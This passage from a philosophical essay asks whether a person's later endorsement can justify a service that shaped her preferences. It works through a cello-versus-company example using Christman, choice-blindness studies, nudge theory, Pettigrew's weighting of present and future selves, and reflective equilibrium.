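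Many services are less thorough than the one the second premise describes. Plenty of smokers, for example, never come to approve of wanting cigarettes. Endorsement is therefore some evidence about where a want came from, and its strength depends on how often services change the approval too. Suppose people endorse 90 per cent of the wants they would have had anyway but only 30 per cent of those that a clumsy steward instils. Endorsement is then three times as likely if the want arose without the steward. A more skilful steward who also influences what people approve of might raise the 30 per cent to 90, and endorsement would then be no evidence of where the want came from.

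The conclusion also doesn't show that a want produced by a service is bad for the person who has it. Hayek's pupils, for example, may be better off for having learned to love poetry. To conclude that the client's endorsement can't justify the service, we would need a further premise that approval produced by a service never counts in that service's favour. Someone who thinks a friend did them good by teaching them to love opera, and to be glad that they love it, might reject this premise. But they would then need another objection to a steward who teaches the client to love sorting buttons and to be proud of it.

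Endorsement also fails the invariance test if, after either year, the client is glad to prefer the life she got. Pettigrew asks when a person must endorse a preference for it to count as autonomous, and both obvious answers have problems. If the person must endorse it while having it, a willing addict's preference for the drug counts as autonomous. If the person must endorse it beforehand, the preferences of many people who have been through a major change don't count, and the adoptive parent's wouldn't either.

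Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) rejects the proposal to look for agreement among all of a person's wants, standards and principles instead of treating any one level as decisive. It objects that severe conditioning could produce the agreement. Extending the requirement to a whole life plan doesn't help, because somebody can manipulate an entire life "coherently".

### Judging a want by how it was formed

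Christman's own proposal is to examine the history of the want. In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (Christman 1991), he holds that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if four conditions hold:

- The person was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
- The person did not resist that development when attending to it, or would not have resisted it had they attended.
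- The lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless the person had autonomously chosen to be exposed to it.
- The reflection and the resulting desires are at least minimally rational, which rules out glaring inconsistencies.

The third condition stops the regress. It requires certain impairments to be absent, and does not ask for yet another layer of approval.

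Christman stresses that what matters is a person's attitude towards the process that formed a desire, not towards the desire itself. A person may not want to fall in love with somebody until it happens, but the love is still their own if they have no objection to how it came about. Unlike judging the client by her January preferences, this test allows for growth. Her love of company can be her own even if she hadn't wanted to develop it, provided she wouldn't have resisted the way it happened.

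Christman (2004), in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, revised the test so that it depended on whether the person would feel deeply alienated from a trait if they reflected on it in the light of its history. A revolutionary may be devoted to her cause only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, it isn't autonomous. But a man who thinks his parents were too strict may still accept the way he turned out.

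The revised test is easier for a steward to satisfy. Suppose the steward hides invitations from the client's friends so that she has nothing to do but practise. When she finds out in December, she is furious about the trick but still loves the cello. Her love of the cello fails the 1991 conditions because she would have resisted the process had she known about it, but it passes the 2004 test because she doesn't want to be rid of it.

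Suppose the steward also teaches the client to approve of such methods. In January, before hiding any invitations, the steward persuades her that a good mentor may decide whom a pupil sees. When she finds out in December, she thinks the steward was right to hide them. She now passes the later test, and she may also pass the second of the earlier conditions, because after January she would no longer have resisted. The result depends on how the steward persuaded her.

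If the steward kept her short of sleep and repeated the doctrine until she stopped objecting, Christman's third condition excludes the result. His *Autonomy and Personal History* criticises a similar test by Robert Young because severe conditioning might make people identify with a desire even after they learn where it came from.

But perhaps the client was rested and calm, heard the arguments on both sides, and came to agree because she admired the steward. Nothing inhibited her reflection, although she was reflecting with standards she had learned from the steward. Christman's 2004 version excludes influences that guarantee a particular result. That might exclude the steward's charm if it was certain to work, but it would also exclude much good teaching whose effects a teacher can predict. If the charm only made her agreement likely, she still passes the test.

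The brutal steward therefore fails the test, but it's unclear whether the charming one does. To decide, we would need a fuller account of what distorts reflection. We can't base that account on the client's approval, because her approval is what we are checking. Christman himself points out that discussions of paternalism overlook how a paternalist's own actions can affect whether someone counts as autonomous.

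Christman's test of whether a want is a person's own has a different limit when the steward is honest. If the client knows about every method the steward uses and objects to none of them, her love of the cello after lessons passes the test, and so does her love of company after a year of parties. Since either want could become her own, the test can't be used to choose between them.

### Changes that people make for themselves

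Nora Ammann, who writes about the effects of advanced AI on human values, also judges whether a change in values is legitimate by how it comes about. Her central idea is self-determination. For her, a change is legitimate when it is part of how people shape their own lives, as when someone sets out to learn to appreciate music. Influence that undermines people's capacity for self-determination is illegitimate.

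Ammann adds that preventing a legitimate change can also wrong someone. She borrows Mill's argument that people have often been mistaken about what is valuable and so need room to change their minds. Somebody can take that room away without using force. If a school measures everything by grades, pupils may stop noticing curiosity and wisdom, and then they can't see that the grades leave anything out. Similarly, a steward who planned each week from the client's ratings of company and the cello might prevent her from ever discovering gardening.

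Christman's test looks back at how a want arose. Ammann also gives the steward a reason to ask whether the client will still be able to revise her values afterwards. A year of lessons that leaves no time for anything else protects that ability less well than one with free weekends. But self-determination is a matter of degree, and the steward can affect it too. A client inspired by the steward may pursue the cello with great initiative, and it is hard to say how much of the resulting change is her own doing.

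### Defending choices one did not make

Christman's and Ammann's accounts both require people to be reasonably good at examining themselves. In a 2004 essay, Christman raises doubts about whether they are, using the example of Jude in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*. Jude loves his cousin Sue but feels bound to his estranged wife. When he reflects on his feelings for Sue, he mistakes them for friendly concern, although his jealousy is a more accurate sign of what he feels.

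Experiments on "choice blindness" show how easily people can misreport their own preferences. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the switches. In the other cases, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning details found only in the face they had rejected.

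People have little at stake when choosing between strangers' faces, but a study of moral opinions found similar results. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg surveyed 160 people and secretly reversed two of the statements each had rated. When participants reread their answers aloud, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and about half argued for the opposite of a view they had just expressed.

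The effects can also last. Strandberg and colleagues, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), secretly altered people's answers about political issues. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments for the altered answers. These findings come from an experiment with 140 people, and a second with 232 replicated them.

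These results support the second premise of the problem of induced endorsement, at least for brief reflection. People can sincerely defend an attitude that someone else has secretly inserted into their answers. The political experiments also suggest that asking for reasons can strengthen the attitude, so a steward who asks the client to explain why she loves the cello may strengthen that love while trying to test it.

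The experiments provide much weaker evidence about reflection that lasts for months. Participants usually had a minute or so to comment, and the follow-up a week later measured whether the new attitude had persisted, not how a week of careful thought would have affected it. The experimenters also concealed the trick, whereas Christman asks what people would think once they knew how a want had arisen. Some evidence suggests that better reflection helps. Petitmengin and colleagues, in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), ran a version of the face experiment in which an interviewer helped participants recall in detail how they had made their choice. Participants detected 80 per cent of the switches with this help, compared with about a third without it.

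The client, unlike someone holding the wrong photograph, is not mistaken about what she chose, so remembering her choice better would not remove her later love of the cello.

### Self-knowledge with other people's help

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, defends endorsement without relying on introspection alone. Brown treats authenticity as having several dimensions, so one person can be more authentic than another in one respect and less so in a different one. Two of these dimensions are "volitional alignment", which means acting on the desires one reflectively endorses, and self-understanding. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but deeply wants to be a painter. To live authentically, she must first recognise that she doesn't endorse her wish to please her parents, and then act on the wish she does endorse.

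Brown accepts that people partly construct their second-order desires. The lawyer's frustration might have begun only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself practising law. But Brown thinks temperament and circumstances limit which desires a person can construct and still flourish. Other people often see these limits more clearly than the person does. A mother might ask a brash son who wants to be an oncologist how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month.

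Much of the article concerns recommender systems. Brown argues that they frustrate users' second-order desires by relying on uninformative signals from behaviour, although they can also prompt users to question who they are. Users can draw false conclusions about themselves from unexplained recommendations, so Brown wants recommenders that people can control and that explain their suggestions.

The same advice would improve the steward's service. If the steward tells the client, "I suggest company because you seem happier on the days you see people", the client can check the claim against her own experience and ask her friends whether they agree. But the suggestion may lead her to see more people, and so become someone who is suited to company. Friends who knew her before the service began could tell her whether the steward's description was true of her then, but not whether it ought to decide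 what she does now.

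## Judging an intervention before and after it

Governments also consider people's own approval when deciding how to influence them. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommended "nudges", which steer people towards better choices without removing any options. For example, a cafeteria might list fruit above cake, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension scheme that they are free to leave. Thaler and Sunstein said that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

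The phrase is meant to restrict a government to helping people reach ends they already have. A year of cello lessons is much more than a nudge, but the steward must also decide whether the client's own judgement can justify a service, and whether to consult that judgement before or after the service.

### The conditions for asking

Thaler and Sunstein were concerned with decisions that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) reads them as saying that a nudge is legitimate if an idealised version of the person after the nudge would assent to it. This version has all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and reasoning power, and no biases. The test is hypothetical, since nobody can give a person such powers.

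Pettigrew thinks we should ask people whether they are glad that somebody nudged them into a choice, as well as whether they are glad of the choice. The answers can differ because some people want to run their own lives, even if they make mistakes. A diner who wants this might be glad that she chose the fruit and still resent the cafeteria for steering her towards it.

Idealising also requires deciding which attitudes are irrational. Suppose a worker pays £140 a month into a pension and the government nudges her to pay £200. The extra £60 would do her more good in retirement, but she cares so little about her retired self that she would rather spend it now. Her idealised self will approve of the nudge if idealising removes this attitude as irrational, but not otherwise. Theorists of rationality disagree about whether such attitudes are irrational. Pettigrew thinks that a government should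 nearly always use the person's own conception of rationality, although it might correct one that rests on misleading evidence.

### Sugden's charge of ambiguity

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, the economist Sugden (2016) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of "as judged by themselves".

Sometimes the phrase refers to what people would choose if they made no errors, as if there were a rational agent inside each of them. This meaning covers many cases, but the actual person may not share the judgement. Sugden describes Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years, believing it is sensible. An expert may say that an error-free Bill would have eaten less fat, but the real Bill never judged his diet to be bad for him before his heart attack. Sugden thinks that nudging Bill on these grounds is straightforward paternalism, whether or not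 it is justified.

At other times the phrase refers to people who admit they are failing to do what they think best. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from his dinner guests, who immediately thanked him because they had found the nuts hard to resist. Their approval was real, but Sugden suspects such cases are much less common than the book implies. Someone who ignores dietary advice may give reasons, possibly mistaken ones, instead of admitting to weakness of will. She may say that her thin grandparents died young, or that she will eat better when she is older.

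In reply, Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, reported an online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent of whom agreed that they had a self-control issue. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, objected that the question covered problems of any size in any part of life, and that it nudged respondents by first telling them that many people believe they have such a problem. He suggested looking at how many people choose to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people locked about 3,000 accounts a week by pressing a "panic button". That figure is low, but it excludes gamblers who know they have a problem and still don't press the button, so neither piece of evidence settles how common self-control problems are.

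The steward's client is neither mistaken nor struggling against temptation, so on either meaning the result depends on when the steward asks.

### Sunstein on when to ask

Sunstein accepts that the test is ambiguous about timing. In many cases this does no harm, because people would welcome the nudge both before and after it. A patient who wants to take his medicine but forgets is glad to get text reminders from his doctor, and a smoker who has failed to quit may be glad to see a frightening picture on the packet.

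A nudge is hard to judge when it creates the preference by which people later judge it. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary is equally content with a cheap or an expensive health plan, whichever she is automatically enrolled in. In another, Thomas accepts an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it, and he thinks he is better off either way.

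Sunstein says the test still rules out nudges whose results people dislike. To choose between nudges whose results people would like, he proposes investigating their welfare directly or finding out what informed people actively choose. Investigating welfare directly requires a way to measure it, which a subjectivist has to base on attitudes such as the client's conflicting ratings. If the client chooses in January, the steward is again relying on the client's earlier preferences. Other people's choices may reflect tastes the client doesn't share.

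Sugden doubts that there is a single answer to whether people approve of a nudge afterwards. Shortly before his operation, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. If his judgement depends on how somebody presents the facts, it can't determine how the doctor should present them. The client's approval is more stable, but she would approve of either life.

Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, object that relying on later approval can permit manipulation. Some researchers have recommended smaller plates in cafeterias to correct a visual illusion that makes people take too much food, and argued that customers are just as satisfied afterwards. But plate size may also signal how much it is proper to eat. A smaller plate might introduce a new social pressure without correcting any error, and we could not tell this from the customers' satisfaction.

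Fabian and Dold would rely instead on preferences that people develop by pursuing an ideal and noticing how the attempt feels. Someone who hopes to be an astronaut may find that she keeps skipping the gym but loves her astrochemistry course, and realise that she would be happier in research. Such preferences are harder to produce by rearranging a menu. But the steward gives the client a whole year to try out a way of life, and either year might leave her with a preference she has tested in this way.

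### Experiences that change the person who judges them

Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that people cannot assess properly in advance. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman 2015) quotes her definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience. It is personally transformative if it changes her point of view enough to substantially revise her core preferences or to change how she experiences being herself. Becoming a parent may be both.

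Edna Ullmann-Margalit had earlier written about what she called big decisions. According to a post by Oxford University Press (2021), she used the term "rationality base" for the resources people draw on when deciding, which many philosophers take to be their beliefs and desires. A big decision changes this base crucially and irreversibly. People cannot simply add up the pros and cons, because they would be using the outlook that the decision will replace. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large.

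Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, explains why Paul thinks ordinary rational choice fails for transformative experiences. To compare options, a person must imagine what each outcome would be like for her and decide how much she values it, which she can't do for a kind of experience she has never had. Critics answer that she could ask people who have had the experience, or that an experience such as parenthood is similar enough to things she already knows. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This finding weakens the claim that people choose in ignorance, but it leaves open whether their present or future values should decide.

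Experiences of this kind also create a problem for Thaler and Sunstein's idealised conditions. If only parenthood can teach someone what parenthood is like, she can't have all the relevant information beforehand. Giving her that information would require making her a parent, which might change her values before she was asked for her judgement. The steward's client already knows what both lives are like, so the only difficulty in her case is that her values will change.

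In *As Judged by Themselves*, first circulated in 2019, Paul and Sunstein (2025) apply these ideas to the test that Sunstein helped to devise. Pettigrew reads them as worried that a person may approve of a nudge only because it changed her values. Paul and Sunstein also observe that people may be happy whichever choice they make, in which case the test gives no unique answer. Fabian and Dold read the 2019 version as a defence of judging nudges by later approval. Pettigrew's reading fits the published paper better, since Paul and Sunstein call the test indeterminate for life-changing experiences. They suggest that direct measures of welfare might settle these cases, but accept that there are serious questions about whether such different lives are comparable.

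### "I'll be glad I did it"

Pettigrew's first example, Happy Parent, is about adoption. He imagines that he has no children and slightly prefers to remain child-free, because he values his friendships, his volunteering and the money he can spend on other projects. He knows that if he adopted, he would probably form such a strong bond with the child that his preference would reverse. He later gives the case these numbers:

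| Happy Parent | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After not adopting | 12 | 8 |

Suppose the government nudges him into adopting. If asked afterwards whether he is glad of the nudge, he will say yes, fully informed and without errors of reasoning. The nudge passes, although the government steered him towards something he didn't want and expected this to change his mind. In a shorter account, *Nudging for Changing Selves* (Cardiff University, 2021), Pettigrew adds that even subliminal messages or emotional blackmail might pass, because the new parent may value the result enough to be glad the government used them.

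Pettigrew compares the test to a way of reasoning that Harman (2009) criticised in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. On a winter's night, someone who would rather stay on the sofa may go for a run because she will be glad she did. This seems sensible, but Harman showed that the same reasoning can justify bad decisions.

In Pettigrew's version of one of her examples, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove this risk. She would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will most likely come to love that child so much that she would not exchange it for any other, including the healthy child she would have had later. She would then be glad she didn't wait, but that seems a bad reason not to wait.

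Deborah's reasoning may be wrong partly for moral reasons, because the cancer would harm her child. So the example alone doesn't prove that later gladness is a poor guide to a person's own good, but it shows how an attachment can make someone glad of a choice whether or not the choice was wise.

### Asking at both times

A simple repair is to require approval both before and after the nudge. This rules out the nudge in Happy Parent, because Pettigrew would have objected to it beforehand. Under the same rule, the steward should provide lessons, because the client would approve of them both before and after a year of them, but would approve of a year of company only afterwards. The one-point preference in January is enough to rule out company.

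Pettigrew rejects the repair because of a case he calls Unhappy Parent, which has the same structure as Bykvist's choice between village and city. At first, he values both lives highly and parenthood slightly more. If he adopted, he would come to value both lives very little, but would still prefer being a parent:

| Unhappy Parent | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 120 | 128 |
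| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

He would approve of a nudge towards adoption both beforehand, when he rates adopting 128 and staying child-free 120, and afterwards, when he rates them 12 and 8. But the nudge leads him from a life he would have rated 120 to one he rates 12. Staying child-free would leave him with only mild regret. As in Bykvist's case, the fact that he prefers a life at both times doesn't show how much he will value it.

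### Weighing present and future selves

In his own solution, Pettigrew still asks whether the person approves both before and after the intervention, but he changes what counts as approval. He uses the term "local utility" for the value a person gives, at one moment, to a whole possible life. He argues that people shouldn't decide by their present local utilities alone, because the present self is choosing on behalf of every self that makes up the person. They should combine the local utilities of their past, present and future selves into a global utility, as a state might try to combine the values of its citizens.

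With one present self and one future self, the global utility of a life $L$ is

$$G(L) = w\,u_{\text{now}}(L) + (1-w)\,u_{\text{later}}(L)$$

where $w$ is the weight on the present self, and $u_{\text{later}}(L)$ is the value that the person would give to $L$ after coming to live it.

Pettigrew thinks a person's present self must normally give some weight to each of their past and future selves, except any whose values it finds morally abhorrent. It may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for it, or to a future self whom the decision will especially affect. It is permitted, but not required, to give less weight to a future self in whom it can't recognise itself.

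In Happy Parent, he supposes that the present self gives itself three times as much weight as the future self, so $w$ is 3/4:

- Life as a parent: (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 6 + 32 = 38
- Child-free life: (3/4 × 12) + (1/4 × 12) = 9 + 3 = 12

Even before he adopts, adoption scores higher, by 38 to 12. Once he has adopted, he will presumably give more weight to the self who loves the child, so adoption will still score higher. The nudge therefore passes. The 4 he would give the child-free life after adopting is not counted, because the self who would give it does not exist in that life.

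With the same weights, Unhappy Parent gives the opposite result:

- Life as a parent: (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 96 + 3 = 99
- Child-free life: (3/4 × 120) + (1/4 × 120) = 90 + 30 = 120

The nudge fails, as Pettigrew wanted, because the future parent's disappointment now counts in the judgment made beforehand and outweighs the present self's slight preference for having a child.

The result in Happy Parent is less comfortable. Pettigrew introduced the case as one in which the nudge seemed illegitimate, but his sum approves of it. The two lives have equal global utility when

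$$8w + 128(1-w) = 12$$

so $w = 116/120$, or about 97 per cent. The nudge passes unless the present self has more than about 97 per cent of the weight. The rating of 128 is responsible for this, and it would not exist if the intervention had not changed what he values.

Pettigrew could reply that a parent's love for a child is a real part of a good life, and that ignoring it because it doesn't exist yet would be shortsighted. That may be right about adoption. But by the same calculation, any government could justify the nudge if it could instil a strong enough attachment. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, a later rating above 24 is enough. A person may disregard a future self with abhorrent values, but that exception needn't apply to someone who has come to adore a harmless and pointless occupation.

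### The weighted sum in the steward's case

Let $w$ be the weight on the client as she is in January. Her starting ratings are 5 for company and 6 for the cello, and after a year of each she would rate the life she got 9 or 8. The sums are

$$\text{Company: } 5w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 4w$$

$$\text{Cello: } 6w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 2w$$

| Weight on the starting self | Company | Cello | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
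| 0 | 9 | 8 | Company |
| 1/4 | 8 | 7.5 | Company |
| 1/2 | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| 3/4 | 6 | 6.5 | Cello |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | Cello |

The verdict changes at $w = 1/2$. A weight of 0 gives Bykvist's comparison, which judges each life by the attitudes the client would hold while living it, and a weight of 1 judges both lives by the client's attitudes at the start. Pettigrew's sum is a compromise between these. For any fixed weight, it ranks the two lives the same way whichever service the steward provides, so it passes the invariance test, but only once someone has chosen the weight.

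The sum gives the client some protection against the steward who would teach her to love sorting buttons. Suppose she would rate that life 1 at the start and 10 after the training. It then scores $10 - 9w$, where $w$ is her starting self's weight, and beats both other lives only if $w$ is less than a fifth. But if a more skilful steward raised the later rating to 30, sorting buttons would win unless her starting self had more than about 81 per cent of the weight.

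Asking at both times can also rule out both services if the client changes the weights. Suppose she gives her starting self a weight of 3/4 in January but only 1/4 in December, because she has come to identify with the woman she has become. In January the cello leads by 6.5 to 6, so she would object to a year of company. In December company leads by 8 to 7.5, even if she has spent the year on lessons, so she would object to the lessons. She could avoid this by giving less weight to the company-loving woman she never became, but Pettigrew leaves such decisions largely to her.

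He considers the objection that changing weights merely bring back the original problem. He answers that a person choosing for a group must consider the other members' values, but need not adopt the weights each member would use if it were their turn to choose. Likewise, the present self may use its own weights. This is a reasonable account of how the client could choose for herself in January. It helps the steward less, because the steward is not one of the client's selves and so has no present weights of her own to use.

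### Weights that nobody has set

Pettigrew admits that the weights are often harder to discover than people's values. Someone planning a nudge might listen to what a person says about their future and look at the choices that person and others have made. If people generally give less weight to future selves they don't identify with, and Pettigrew says he wouldn't recognise himself as a parent, then he probably gives that future self little weight.

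A person may also never have set any weights. Many people have not considered how much their retirement should matter to them now, and the client may never have considered how much to defer to what she will want in December. Pettigrew asks whether a government may nudge people in this position.

Pettigrew first supposes that someone in Happy Parent has set no weights but, given the chance, would choose weights that favour remaining child-free. On his figures, they would have to give their present self more than about 97 per cent of the weight. It seems wrong for a government to nudge this person into adopting before they have thought about it. Pettigrew doesn't think autonomy explains why, at least if autonomy requires only that people endorse their ends after reflecting on how they acquired them, because the new parent would still endorse parenthood after that reflection. He objects instead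 that a government abuses its power when it shapes its citizens' ends, as it would by putting party political propaganda in schools.

This objection is about who may intervene, so it doesn't show which life is better for the person. A friend with little power might be allowed to intervene where a government is not. The steward has a good deal of power over the client's evenings, which is a reason for restraint. But the steward has to provide either the cello or company, and restraint doesn't determine which is better for the client.

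Pettigrew is more willing to allow a nudge towards what people would choose if they did set their weights. The evidence would usually be statistics about similar people who had thought about the question. He doesn't think relying on this evidence treats anyone as unfree. If nearly everyone who is given a choice between an hour of pleasure and an hour of pain freely chooses the pleasure, we can expect the next person to do the same.

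This works for the steward only if the client would settle on a definite weight. She might give her starting self 55 per cent if asked in a quiet week, but 45 per cent if asked after talking with a friend who had changed careers. That difference would change the choice between the cello and company. The steward might also influence the weight by deciding who talks to the client first. Pettigrew requires strong evidence about how she would set the weights, so in that case the steward could not claim her approval for either life.

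### Whether a better-informed adviser could decide

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, considers whether an AI adviser could settle transformative choices by predicting how they will turn out. He sets aside the biases of existing systems and assumes that AI draws the right conclusions from whatever relevant data exist.

He doubts that the data exist. Utility scales have no common zero or unit, so knowing that a stranger gave parenthood 80 is useless without a way to convert that number to one's own scale. Ratings in words, such as "liked" or "extremely liked", are easier to collect, but people may understand the words differently. Inferring preferences from past choices doesn't help much either, because people who faced a transformative choice didn't know which option would be best for them.

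An adviser could also study the individual. Researchers have proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", which would use someone's emails and social media posts to estimate what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A similar system for parenthood might detect that a person watches many videos of babies. But it would still need a generalisation, such as that people who watch these videos tend to value being parents. Villiger concludes that the prediction would rest either on what similar people valued about parenthood or on the person's own values about other things. He doesn't think either would reveal how this person values parenthood.

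One can object that a prediction can be accurate without coming from a person's own experience, as when a doctor predicts how a patient will respond to a drug the patient has never taken. Villiger therefore grants, for the sake of argument, that the adviser predicts both the value of each outcome and every change in the person's values. He argues that these predictions would still not determine the choice, because how much weight to give present and future preferences is a normative question.

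The steward's case supports him, because the steward knows how the client will rate each life after living it for a year, but still can't choose between them without deciding whether $w$ is above or below one half.

In other cases an accurate adviser could do more than Villiger allows. In Unhappy Parent, the child-free life scores higher unless the present self has more than about 93 per cent of the weight, so a person who learned the figures could decide without choosing an exact weight. And if the client had also rated company above the cello in January, company would score higher at every weight.

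## Reflective equilibrium as a standard for preferences

Even with accurate predictions, the steward's client has to decide how much weight to give her January self. She could try a weight and see what it implies. A weight of one tenth would favour the year of sorting buttons, which would score 9.1 against 8.6 for company and 7.8 for the cello. If she finds this absurd, she can raise the weight, or she can accept the buttons if she is very sure that her later self should count for nearly everything. She can keep adjusting until the weight and her judgements about particular cases fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

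### From logic to preferences

Nelson Goodman described the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked what justifies the rules of logic and of reasoning from experience. He answered that rules and inferences justify each other once they agree. On his account, people bring them into agreement by changing a rule when it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept, and giving up an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change.

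Rawls gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* and applied it to morality. It starts from considered judgements, which people make calmly and confidently, such as the judgement that slavery is unjust. They then look for principles that account for these judgements, and may revise either when the two conflict. Rawls later called the result narrow if the principles only organise what a person already thinks. In a wide equilibrium, the person has also considered rival principles and the arguments for them, and may have changed their mind a good deal.

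For preferences, the starting points are particular rankings, such as preferring an evening's practice to a party. The principles might be substantive, such as "I would rather be good at one thing than passable at many", or formal, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The client could reach a narrow equilibrium by making her existing rankings consistent, but for a wide one she would also have to consider how soloists, parents and monks have lived. The wide version is less likely to preserve a mere habit, but it gives the steward more influence, because somebody has to choose which lives she hears about.

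### Evidence of a person's interests, or what makes them so

If there is a fact about which life is better for the client that doesn't depend on what she concludes, her reflective equilibrium is evidence of that fact, just as the watch in Enoch's example is evidence of the time.

A subjectivist can hold instead that one life is better for her because she would prefer it in reflective equilibrium. On this view no equilibrium can be mistaken. If she could reach two equilibria in which she prefers different lives, either there is no answer to which life is better for her, or there is a separate answer for each equilibrium.

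This affects how much weight she should give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition about a case. If there is an independent truth, she should use whatever weighting is most likely to lead her to it. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, points out that someone who thinks reflection determines the answer can't choose a weighting this way. He considers borrowing the one that works in physics and mathematics, where people can check their answers, but asks why methods suited to subjects with right answers should apply to a subject without them.

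An equilibrium may also fail to last. Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, responds to a proposal that AI should help people reach equilibrium in choices such as which job or mortgage to take. Nagaraj imagines a seventy-year-old man who realises that something he once endorsed on reflection has not held up in experience, and asks whether the earlier or the later assessment should count. If equilibrium is only evidence of what is good for the man, the later assessment may rest on more evidence. If equilibrium determines what is good for him, his interests have changed, and the steward's problem returns.

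### The same starting point and two equilibria

The order in which people revise their views can determine where they end up. Suppose the client has not yet rated the two lives. She starts with one preference and is inclined to accept two principles, with different degrees of confidence:

- *Preference* (2): she prefers a life of cello practice to a life of company.
- *Mastery* (3): doing one difficult thing well matters more than being close to people.
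- *Friendship* (4): being close to people matters more than doing anything well.

Mastery fits her preference, and friendship conflicts with both mastery and the preference. She considers one principle at a time. If a principle conflicts with what she currently accepts, she adds up her confidence on each side and gives up the side with the lower total.

| | Mastery first | Friendship first |
|---|---|---|
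| Step 1 | Mastery fits her preference, so she accepts both | Friendship beats her preference by 4 to 2, so she drops the preference |
| Step 2 | Friendship loses to the two together, by 4 to 5 | Mastery loses to friendship, by 3 to 4 |
| Equilibrium | Cello | Company |

Both results are stable. If she started with friendship and later reconsiders what she gave up, neither her preference nor mastery still outweighs friendship on its own. She would change her mind only if she reconsidered them together, because their combined 5 is greater than friendship's 4.

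A perfectly thorough person would check every combination and choose the cello whichever principle came first. But checking them all settles the choice only because the totals happen to differ. If her confidence in friendship were 5, the two sides would tie. And a person with thirty such commitments would have more than a billion combinations to check.

A steward could exploit this without lying. The client would do all the reflecting herself, but she might come to prefer company if the steward lent her a memoir about friendship in January and a cellist's biography in March, and the cello if the steward lent them in the opposite order.

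To pass the invariance test, reflection would have to cancel both kinds of influence. Let $R(s,p)$ be the ranking the client reaches if she starts in state $s$ and reflects along path $p$, meaning the order in which she meets arguments and experiences. The method passes if

$$R(s_a,p)=R(s_b,q)$$

for all services $a$ and $b$ and all acceptable paths $p$ and $q$. It isn't enough that every path leads the client to the same place from a given start. After a year of company every path might lead her to company, and after a year of lessons every path might lead her to the cello. On the other hand, her views needn't converge on everything. She could end up with different opinions about God or modern music, as long as she ranked the two lives the same way.

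Computer models suggest that this kind of agreement would not come automatically. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated a community whose members were each guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how members deliberated, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. The simulated agents are much simpler than people, so the result is a reason not to assume convergence, but it doesn't prove that people would fail to converge.

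### Who chooses the procedure?

The test refers to "acceptable" paths, and somebody has to decide which those are. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her ideal reflection includes reading the novel, her ideal self is an egoist. Otherwise, she may remain an altruist. Before reading it, she would probably regard the book as brainwashing, but afterwards she would think she had learned a better way to live from it.

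One test for brainwashing is whether the method would have worked with any message, as hypnosis might. Carlsmith replies that people also grow attached to whichever home town or family they have, and nobody calls that brainwashing. The novel wouldn't count as brainwashing under this test anyway, because it persuades people through its content.

Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure. The first is to look for one that is best whatever the person's attitudes. Full information is the most plausible candidate, since someone who has it isn't missing any facts about the world. But information doesn't determine how to settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake. Philosophers therefore add requirements such as vivid imagination, empathy or a calm mood. Carlsmith asks why a calm mood should have more authority than a heated one, and thinks any answer will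 involve a value judgement. The client might favour the cello after an hour of calm reflection but company after an hour at a party.

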